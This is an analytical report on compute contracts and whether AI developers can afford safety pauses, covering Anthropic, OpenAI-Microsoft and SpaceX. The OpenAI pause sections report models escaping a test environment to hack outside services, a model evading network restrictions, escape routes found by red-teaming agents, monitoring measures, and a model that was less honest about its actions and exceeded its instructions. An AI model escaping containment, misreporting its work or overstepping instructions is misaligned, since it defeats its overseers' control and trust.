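Anthropic first published its own total in November, at $895.4 billion, and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later. The total excludes the later TPUs, which would bring it above $1 trillion. Even without them, it exceeds the sum of the named deals by more than $200 billion, so it presumably includes many smaller agreements for buildings and electricity. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) warns that the categories in the S-1 overlap and can't simply be added together.

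*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or is subject to termination rights that can already be used. Nearly all of that $213.8 billion is due after September 2027. It makes up only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due before then.

According to Infobae, about $447.5 billion of the payments fall due before the end of 2030 and the rest between 2031 and 2045. Some agreements for power and data centres run for 20 years and pass fuel costs on to Anthropic without a cap, while the Broadcom chip leases run for five years. The amount due in the next quarter is a better guide to whether Anthropic can afford to stop training next month than a commitment for 2040.

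### Three months without training

Suppose Anthropic decides its next model is too dangerous to keep training and halts all training for three months, much longer than OpenAI's pauses in 2026. Spreading the three large minimums evenly over their terms gives a rough estimate of the rent during the halt.

| Contract | Minimum, $ billion | Months | Per year | Per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 121.3 | 88 | 16.5 | 4.1 |
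| Amazon | 110.0 | 120 | 11.0 | 2.8 |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | 79 | 6.8 | 1.7 |
| Together | 276.2 | | 34.4 | 8.6 |

With Google's October minimum, the result is about $33 billion a year, or $8.4 billion a quarter. The higher figure of $8.6 billion is half of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

A training halt would idle only some of these machines. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. That share of the $8.6 billion is about $5.7 billion, which is probably more than a halt would idle, since research and internal use could continue.

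Real payments aren't spread evenly either. The payment schedule that Cape Fear Advisors take from the S-1 shows $5.2 billion for longer-term commitments in the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028. A halt in late 2026 would therefore leave less paid-for capacity idle than the example suggests, and a halt in 2028 would leave more.

A stricter test includes everything Anthropic owes. According to the November amendment, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, or about $17.7 billion a quarter, slightly more than the company's revenue in the third quarter. At the end of September Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The share sale was to bring in about $79.4 billion more, and a private placement with suppliers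 another $26 billion. The total, about $237 billion, would cover thirteen quarters of these bills without any revenue, ignoring wages and other costs.

Anthropic would owe this money whether or not it paused. Under a take-or-pay contract, a customer that uses fewer machines doesn't save money, but it owes nothing extra. The minimums also cover the whole term. If Google and Amazon compare spending with the minimum only at the end, Anthropic could use less for three months and more later without owing a shortfall. Yearly minimums would give it less room to do this.

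### Selling the idle machines

Anthropic could instead use the machines to serve customers. It says in the S-1 that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute." Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) described usage limits and outages caused by capacity not keeping up with demand. A November survey by the research firm Futurum, which Patience cites, found that limits had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days at 62% of companies using Claude, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini.

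If Anthropic halted training, it could first use the idle machines to replace expensive rented ones. It bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, and says this cost significantly more than comparable compute under its long contracts. Cape Fear Advisors thinks Anthropic would give up the SpaceX machines first. But that would take 90 days' notice, so the savings would begin just as a three-month halt ended. A six-month halt would save much more rent.

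The other use for the idle capacity is to serve more customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar spent. At that rate, it would have to sell only about 15% of the idle capacity to earn back the $5.7 billion rent on all of it. If marketing and fees to sales partners are included, it would have to sell about 18%, which would bring in about $7 billion in extra sales.

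That is a lot to sell in three months, but it's comparable to the company's recent growth. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. The survey shows that many customers want more capacity, but not how much more they would pay for it. Some would have sent the same requests a few hours later anyway, and subscribers may expect higher limits at the same price. The machines are probably suitable, since Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads."

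This would stop working if supply overtook demand. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the machines. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic brings in about $68 billion a year. The company warns that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to pay for it. If sales have not caught up by then, a training halt would leave machines idle. Anthropic might try to sublet them, if its contracts allow it, but TPUs would be harder to place than Nvidia chips. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA points out in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* that TPUs suit a narrower group of users.

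A long halt could also reduce demand. Anthropic's bills are fixed for years, while most of its customers pay according to use and can leave quickly. *Anthropic Has No Moat*, by the developer Lasn, argues that a customer can switch models in an afternoon. Lasn puts Claude's lead over models that anyone can download at about four months, with commercial rivals closer behind. A three-month halt would use up most of that lead. After about six months, Anthropic might be selling an outdated model from machines it had rented to train a better one. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue, so losing even two of them would hurt. Not every business can switch as fast as a single developer, but the newsletter thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using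 AI to improve AI.

If Anthropic halts because an unfinished model is dangerous, it can keep selling the current one. But if researchers find the same flaw in the model customers are using, Anthropic may have to withdraw that too, and would then have nothing to run on the idle machines. Anthropic warns in the S-1 that it may need to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense."

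Finally, the terms of some of Anthropic's financing depend on its growth. It may pay Broadcom for part of its leases with up to $42 billion in notes that can convert into shares. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert them at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost almost $1.7 billion more a year. A long pause could trigger these terms if Anthropic lost customers during it, though a pause that didn't hurt sales would not do so by itself.

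On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him saying that the listing put the company in a stronger financial position. The accounts support this for a halt of one quarter, but they do not show whether Anthropic would accept losing its customers in a halt of a year. Its S-1 also makes most slowdowns conditional on rivals slowing down too.

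Refusing to allow a particular use of a model costs a developer less than stopping training. Anthropic estimates that customers who violated its usage policy supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Losing all of them would have cost it less than $0.8 billion a quarter. A developer with this much cash could not convincingly claim that its compute bills forced it to tolerate such customers.

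### Running Claude on several kinds of chip

Anthropic's own software distributes work among Trainium, TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD. The company says this lowers costs and reduces its dependence on any one supplier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*.

To move a model to a new kind of chip, engineers first have to adapt its software. Programmers use CUDA for Nvidia chips and the XLA compiler for TPUs, while Trainium and AMD chips have their own tools. Engineers have to rewrite or retune the short routines that do the heaviest arithmetic, because code that suits one chip can run well below full speed on another. A frontier model is too large for a single chip, so they also have to change how they split it across chips. The best split depends on how much memory each chip has and how fast the chips can exchange data.

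Then the engineers have to check that the model still behaves the same way. Chips differ in how they round numbers and order calculations, and small deviations can add up over billions of operations. Anthropic reported that a faulty setting on its TPU servers in August 2025 made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Engineers therefore need to repeat at least some of the safety tests that a model passed on one chip when they move it to another.

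A developer can move customers' requests gradually by running the old and new versions side by side. To move a training run, engineers have to stop it, save the weights and the running averages that guide further training, convert them for the new machines, and restart on a large enough cluster. If the run then becomes unstable, they must find out whether the new chips caused it. Most developers would therefore prefer to finish a run where they began it.

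If a supplier raised its price or withdrew machines, Anthropic could quickly move customers' requests to any free capacity, but it has little because demand already exceeds supply. Its portable software would help much more if the market had spare capacity or if a training halt freed machines elsewhere.

The suppliers of Anthropic's four kinds of chip are also not four independent groups. Nvidia chips reach Anthropic through Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda, so it can replace one of these companies without changing its software. Trainium comes only from Amazon. Google designs all TPUs, whether Anthropic gets them from Google or through Broadcom. The Nvidia deals are less separate than they appear, because Nvidia has financial ties to both Lambda and Nscale. Financial Express' *Anthropic's $35 billion Lambda Deal* reports that Nvidia holds the lease on Lambda's data centre in Texas, sells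 Lambda the chips and owns part of the company. Nvidia is also an investor in Nscale and has discussed guaranteeing some of its debt.

Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence on the big cloud companies through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips itself and has them installed in dedicated buildings that other companies operate. It secures the building early and chooses most of the chips later, so chip companies still have to compete for space in a building that Anthropic already controls. In Williamson's terms, this postpones the point at which a buyer becomes tied to one seller. But the agreements for the building and its power can last four times as long as a chip lease, so Anthropic is replacing some of its dependence on Amazon and Google with dependence on landlords and power companies.

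### Suppliers that are also investors, sales channels and rivals

In its S-1, Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, cloud providers, distributors and competitors, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. It also warns that its business could suffer if suppliers limited, repriced or ended its access to compute. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in an S-1, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence that a supplier has threatened to do so, and the figures on sales and ownership are more informative.

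Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Businesses that already use Amazon's cloud can buy Claude there and pay on the same bill. The cloud companies also learn Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could influence how much compute they allot to Anthropic.

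Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that the share, including Microsoft, was 48% in the first half of 2026. If it stayed the same in the third quarter, the three companies brought in about $8.1 billion of revenue, almost as much as the $8.6 billion a quarter that Anthropic owes them in the example. Anthropic could therefore lose customers as well as machines if it left Amazon. Some would buy directly from Anthropic, but a bank whose security staff have approved only Amazon's service might take months to do so.

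The same ties make the suppliers depend on Anthropic. At the offer price, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion, so either would lose money by damaging the company. Amazon built its Rainier data-centre campus to train and run Anthropic's models. SpaceX may depend on Anthropic even more. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, about $5.0 billion. In Emerson's terms, dependence is high on both sides. But Google, Microsoft and SpaceX are also Anthropic's rivals, and could gain if it stopped training and they did not.

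The suppliers have little say as shareholders. Amazon's shares carry no votes, and it has no seat on the board. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust without a financial stake elects four of the seven directors. But Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, in $5 billion instalments that Anthropic receives only as it reaches set levels of computing capacity. If Anthropic chose to expand more slowly for safety reasons, that money would arrive later, even if Amazon supported the decision.

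## OpenAI and Microsoft, from one cloud to several

OpenAI had to rent all of its compute from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, from July 2019 to January 2025, whereas Anthropic can spread its work across several suppliers. OpenAI has since won the right to buy from any cloud company and sell through any of them, in return for placing a very large order with Microsoft and extending Microsoft's licence. The known safety disputes between the two companies concerned Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models and staff, and none involved a threat to withdraw compute.

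### Four agreements in seven years

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the partnership was exclusive from then on, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI announced at the time that Microsoft would be its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling technology that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defined AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

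The 2019 contract also affected a safety promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter. If another safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, put this promise at the top of a list of safety demands, and chief executive Sam Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger, according to a New Yorker investigation quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, and now says he doesn't remember the exchange. The provision let Microsoft block only one way of keeping the promise, since OpenAI could still have helped a rival without merging with it. Microsoft apparently never had to use it. When OpenAI's board approached Anthropic about a merger in November 2023, Amodei, by then Anthropic's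 chief executive, declined.

In January 2025 Microsoft replaced exclusivity with a right of first refusal. OpenAI could rent new capacity elsewhere, but it had to give Microsoft the chance to supply it first. Such a right discourages other bidders, who may spend months preparing an offer and then lose the order to Microsoft. Microsoft announced the change on the day OpenAI presented Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre programme with other partners. The programme later grew to include a site in Abu Dhabi.

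OpenAI (2025) published the next terms in October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft supported the change and received a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI could now publish the weights of models that meet certain capability criteria. The wording suggests that it had previously needed Microsoft's agreement to do so.

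The October agreement also changed what would happen if OpenAI built AGI. Until then, OpenAI alone could declare that it had built AGI, and Fortune (2025) describes such a declaration as a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. An independent panel of experts must now verify the declaration, and less depends on the result. Microsoft's rights to models and products run to 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first.

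Microsoft (2026) announced the current terms in April 2026. OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud, though they normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20% of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a cap. These payments no longer depend on technical progress, so a finding of AGI would not stop them.

| Agreement | Where OpenAI may buy compute | Where it may sell its models | Microsoft's rights to the technology |
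|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft only | Microsoft as preferred partner | Technology short of AGI |
| January 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declines | Access for other companies' software only on Azure | As before, to 2030 |
| October 2025 | Anywhere, with $250 billion more from Azure | As before until AGI, with exceptions; other products on any cloud | Exclusive until AGI; models and products to 2032, even after AGI |
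| April 2026 | Anywhere, with Microsoft as primary partner | Any cloud, Azure first | Models and products to 2032, not exclusive |

OpenAI reduced its dependence on Microsoft through negotiations in which both companies had leverage. OpenAI needed Microsoft's support for its restructuring, because part of a large investment by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on it. Microsoft wanted to remove the risk that OpenAI would declare AGI and cut it off. As the theory of hold-up would suggest, Microsoft gained a stake, a large order and longer rights. But it did not dictate the terms, since it gave up control over where OpenAI could buy compute.

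Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had cloud contracts with Amazon and Google before the April amendment. By then the remaining dispute was mostly about sales. OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, complained in an April memo that the partnership limited the company's reach among businesses, according to index.vn. The same report says that Amazon agreed in February to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and that OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon.

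OpenAI has committed to spend about $750 billion on compute by the end of the decade, about fifteen times its yearly revenue. The $750 billion figure is from the Wall Street Journal, as cited in *Hyperscaler-Aktien nach dem OpenAI-Schock* on a German investor site. Even if the whole $250 billion for Azure falls within that period, Microsoft accounts for only a third of the total. OpenAI depends much less on Microsoft than it did when Microsoft was its only supplier, but it owes far more to its suppliers overall.

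The licence creates a different safety problem. A developer that withholds a model usually controls every copy of it, but under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's research rights extended even to models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. The two companies' announcements don't say whether Microsoft could offer its customers a model that OpenAI had withheld. Something similar had already happened in India.

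### Testing GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review new models before their first release or later deployment. Microsoft says the companies used this process for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

According to the New Yorker investigation, Microsoft nevertheless tested GPT-4 on people in India in 2022 through its search engine Bing, without telling them. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays that the test bypassed the joint board and that OpenAI had reportedly advised against it.

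Microsoft has changed its account of how it tested its chatbot in India. In February 2023, after the new Bing chatbot had disturbed users with hostile replies, a spokesperson said the company had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India since late 2020. Fortune (2023) found a complaint from November 2022 by a user there, whom the chatbot had called "irrelevant and doomed". The spokesperson's statement didn't mention GPT-4 or the safety board. In June 2024 Microsoft told the New York Times that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models at all. It later confirmed that some of the tests had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

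If OpenAI did advise against the test, this is the clearest case in which its tie to Microsoft overrode a safety choice. OpenAI wanted a delay, but Microsoft already had the model and could go ahead. A second cloud provider would not have changed that. A contract that made the board's approval binding, with a penalty for ignoring it, might have helped. Neither company has published the board's legal powers, so it is unclear whether OpenAI lacked the means to stop the test or chose not to use them. The test was also small, and it shows little about what Microsoft would do with a model that OpenAI considered dangerous.

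### Microsoft's job offer in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them, and wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

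The offer weakened the board because it made it easy for staff to leave. Other technology companies were also trying to recruit them, but only Microsoft had both the machines and a licence to the models they had been working on. Nadella said in an interview that week that Microsoft had the people, compute, data and rights to carry on even if OpenAI disappeared. Finding another cloud provider would hardly have helped the board, because it stood to lose its workforce.

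The directors faced pressure from employees as well as from Microsoft's offer. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's removal put that sale in doubt. Many also simply wanted him back. No one knows whether the board would have held out if Microsoft had not intervened. Nadella said throughout that Microsoft was committed to its partnership with OpenAI and would work with Altman at either company.

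Whether the dismissal was about safety is also disputed. In March 2024, a law firm's review for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the directors were defending their ability to oversee safety, though they were not trying to stop any particular model. The episode is good evidence that a supplier can undermine a developer's board, but weaker evidence that Microsoft prevented a safety choice.

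### The pledge of 20% for alignment research

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, which aimed to find, within four years, ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Shapira reported that month, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, that OpenAI had said it would dedicate 20% of its compute to this work. In the announcement, OpenAI specified 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over the next four years.

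This wording made the pledge smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's capacity quadrupled after July 2023, for example, a fifth of the original capacity would be only 5% of the new total. OpenAI could also have left most of the spending for the later years. According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a second-hand summary, the team got even less, with a share of 1% to 2%, often on the oldest hardware.

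Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI set compute budgets at quarterly meetings and that researchers could ask for more in between. People familiar with the superalignment team said that its requests were routinely turned down. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was involved in the decisions. Neither replied to Fortune's questions. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that the team had struggled for compute. Altman answered that Leike was right that there was "a lot more to do" and that OpenAI was committed to doing it. OpenAI disbanded the team that month.

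In this account, OpenAI's own managers made the decision, and Microsoft is not mentioned. Dependence on Microsoft may have contributed indirectly, because OpenAI could not yet turn to Microsoft's competitors on its own terms when it ran short of chips. But OpenAI made its pledge under the same exclusive contract and promised only a share of the computing capacity it already had. It could have kept the promise by training or serving somewhat less. Unless somebody finds evidence that Microsoft objected, the explanation is that OpenAI's managers were unwilling to make that cut.

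### The pause in August 2026

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed these workloads one by one, restarting some under new controls and changing others before restarting them.

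OpenAI gained a second reason for caution on 7 August, when it determined that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the hack, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release, according to an official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

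OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads that had yet to move to better protected systems. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued. The company used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring.

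Under the framework, OpenAI had committed to pausing development at the Critical level, as Forlini notes. This makes it more likely that OpenAI really wanted the pause, because the policy predates both the incident and any pressure over it. But a company may not keep such a commitment. Anthropic once made a comparable promise about models whose capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, and dropped it in February 2026, according to Axios.

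### The pause in September 2026

On 20 September a research model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training the model and decided not to resume. It then halted all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The September halt was therefore broader than the August pause, which had mainly affected reinforcement learning on models close to release.

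During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found several ways out through software flaws and misconfigured services, which OpenAI repaired. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The broader halt may have been a little shorter, since OpenAI first stopped only the affected run.

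Outsiders have only partly checked whether this was long enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

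Also in September, OpenAI scrapped the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latest models, citing safety concerns* (2026) treats this and the training pause as one decision about one model. OpenAI said they were separate, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to exceed its instructions without asking. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business. OpenAI planned to train further on the same base model, so it did not lose its whole investment. It also still had a new product to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which it had released less than a month earlier.

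### What the pauses cost

OpenAI's August statement mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but no supplier or compute contract. Reports on the September halt likewise give only security reasons for stopping and restarting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, presents pauses and withheld models as part of the company's normal safety process and accepts that new safety requirements slow its releases. Nobody has published an estimate of what either pause cost. Experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the July hack, a separate expense, had probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

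OpenAI's commitments give a rough upper limit for its rent during the September halt. Spread evenly over the four years from 2027 to 2030, $750 billion comes to about $188 billion a year, or $5.7 billion for 11 days. The real figure must be much lower, since compute spending in 2026 was well below that average and the machines serving customers kept running during the halt. If OpenAI's contracts are take-or-pay like Anthropic's, the halt added nothing to its rent but set it back 11 days.

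The safeguards that followed may take up more compute than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (the running of models) that it monitors. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about 7% of a year. If OpenAI monitors more than about a third of everything its machines do, the monitoring uses more compute each year than OpenAI would lose by shutting down every machine for 25 days. A developer short of chips might therefore find it harder to sustain such monitoring than to pause for two weeks.

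Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI raised the planned compute spending it showed investors from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July. OpenAI paused frontier training twice in the following three months, and no supplier is known to have objected. These pauses are the best available examples of a developer stopping such training while it owed its suppliers enormous sums. They show that large compute contracts don't make a pause of one or two weeks impossible.

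Pausing has also become easier. Since the September incident, OpenAI has built a central control that can cut off a research job's further output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control is part of the systems that run the models, so OpenAI apparently doesn't need a cloud provider's help to use it.

A halt of several months would be a harder test, mainly because of competitors. Toner told WBOI that the leading companies are racing each other, so it is doubtful that they will weigh the risks as the public would want. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the slowdowns in Fortune (2026) but asked for predictable, verifiable pacing across all frontier developers instead of ad hoc decisions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for tools to coordinate pacing across companies and countries.

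A longer halt in training would also affect OpenAI's suppliers if it slowed sales. In late November OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, hardly more than it had been two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal target for the quarter. The pauses and the cancelled model may have contributed, but so may competition from Anthropic, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. Oracle, which has one of the largest OpenAI contracts, lost 9% of its market value when the news came out. Suppliers that had no reason to object to 11 days without training might well object to a halt that made them doubt OpenAI could pay them.

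## When a compute supplier can cut a customer off

In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from Elon Musk's SpaceX. SpaceX, which had bought Musk's AI company xAI in February, also develops Grok, a competitor of Claude. Three months before the deal, Musk had called Anthropic "evil". He now wrote on X that he had spent a lot of time with its senior staff and was impressed. He added that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), who quotes these posts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk would decide what harms humanity.

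### What is known about the contract

The press release did not contain this condition, and it is unclear whether the contract does, according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (2026). The contract is secret. US rules require a company to file even an ordinary commercial contract if its business substantially depends on it, and on 29 May the Securities and Exchange Commission's staff asked SpaceX what consideration it had given to filing this one, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. SpaceX argued that it did not have to file the contract because either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to the same firm's *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026).

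The exit terms are better documented, but the published versions differ. The last column below shows the time from the signing on 3 May, except in the last row.

| Date in 2026 | Source | When either side may first give notice | Earliest end of the lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX's prospectus | At any time | August 2026 |
| 28 May | Musk on X | After 180 days | January 2027 |
| 1 June | SpaceX's amended prospectus | After three months | November 2026 |
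| 26 October | Anthropic's S-1 | January and March 2027 | April and June 2027 |

Willison (2026) reproduces the May wording, and Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (2026) quotes the June amendment. Three months plus 90 days of notice comes to about 180 days, so Musk may have counted the notice as part of the lease. The October terms probably run longer because the two companies amended the agreements and added capacity over the summer. The dates in the last row come from Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Infobae had found no report of either side giving notice by mid-November.

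SpaceX asked for the short term, according to Musk. CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic* reports that he wrote in May that SpaceX would not leave Anthropic "hanging" but might need the machines back "if compute gets super tight". The original rent would have brought in almost $45 billion over three years, according to NDTV (2026), but under the more flexible June terms SpaceX could count on only about six months of rent, or at most $7.5 billion.

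In July, a day after SpaceX launched its Grok 4.5 model, Musk responded to speculation that he might end Anthropic's lease. According to the Miami Herald, he wrote that he would "never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly" and pointed out that SpaceX launches competitors' satellites on fair terms. A post on X protects Anthropic much less than a contract clause would, and this one lets Musk decide what counts as hurting the company badly.

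### Why the notice clause may be the stronger weapon

If the contract contains a safety clause, SpaceX would have to point to something Claude had done and argue that it harmed humanity, and it might have to defend that argument in court. The notice clause lets SpaceX end the lease without giving a reason. It could do so because it wanted the machines for Grok, because another tenant offered more, or because Musk had changed his mind about Anthropic.

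Musk seems to rely on the notice clause. At a conference on 18 November, he said that either party could terminate these short-term deals, and that he would "obviously" end them if he felt Anthropic was doing something "really terrible for the world", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO*. A safety clause would mainly let SpaceX act faster, since it might allow SpaceX to switch the machines off at once. Under the notice clause, SpaceX can't give notice before January 2027 and must then wait 90 days.

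SpaceX can also bargain by threatening to give notice. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if data centres become scarcer, SpaceX could cancel and re-offer the contract at two to three times the price, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX’s Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it*. Doubling the full rent of $3.1 billion a month would cost Anthropic an extra $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

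By the logic of hold-up, Anthropic should refuse to pay the doubled price if moving is cheaper. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion when the rent was $1.25 billion a month. If that cost has grown in proportion to the rent, it is now about $7 billion to $12 billion, which Anthropic would save within four months by not paying the doubled price. But it would need to find capacity elsewhere, and Musk said in October that SpaceX had itself tried to rent some and found none of any type, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*.

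If that is still true in the spring of 2027, Anthropic would have to weigh the higher rent against the sales it would lose without the machines. Those lost sales could be large, given that SpaceX's rent at the full rate is $37.2 billion a year, more than Anthropic's yearly minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. There is no sign that SpaceX has asked for a change in Anthropic's policies instead of money.

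### What SpaceX would lose

SpaceX also needs Anthropic's payments. Anthropic apparently paid it about $5.0 billion in the third quarter, about a third of SpaceX's revenue. That was more than SpaceX's profit, which was $4.4 billion according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. Bloomberg relied on one person to identify Anthropic as the customer, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026).

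SpaceX would also struggle to use Colossus 1 itself. Bloomberg found that the company had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres because of delays and mismatched chips (cited in Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). The Colossus data centre used less than half its computing capacity in 2025. In August 2026 Musk temporarily renamed an internal group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", the New York Times reported (cited in IBTimes UK, 2026, *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*).

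But SpaceX could rent the machines to another customer. Musk says it could rent out its compute "several times over", and Teslarati's *Google wants more of SpaceX, reveals Elon Musk* reports his claim that Google has asked for more. Google already pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips, or about $8,400 per chip. Anthropic's original rent comes to less than $5,700 per chip a month, although the two companies may be getting different kinds of chip. SpaceX could look for a new customer during the 90 days Anthropic would have to move its work elsewhere.

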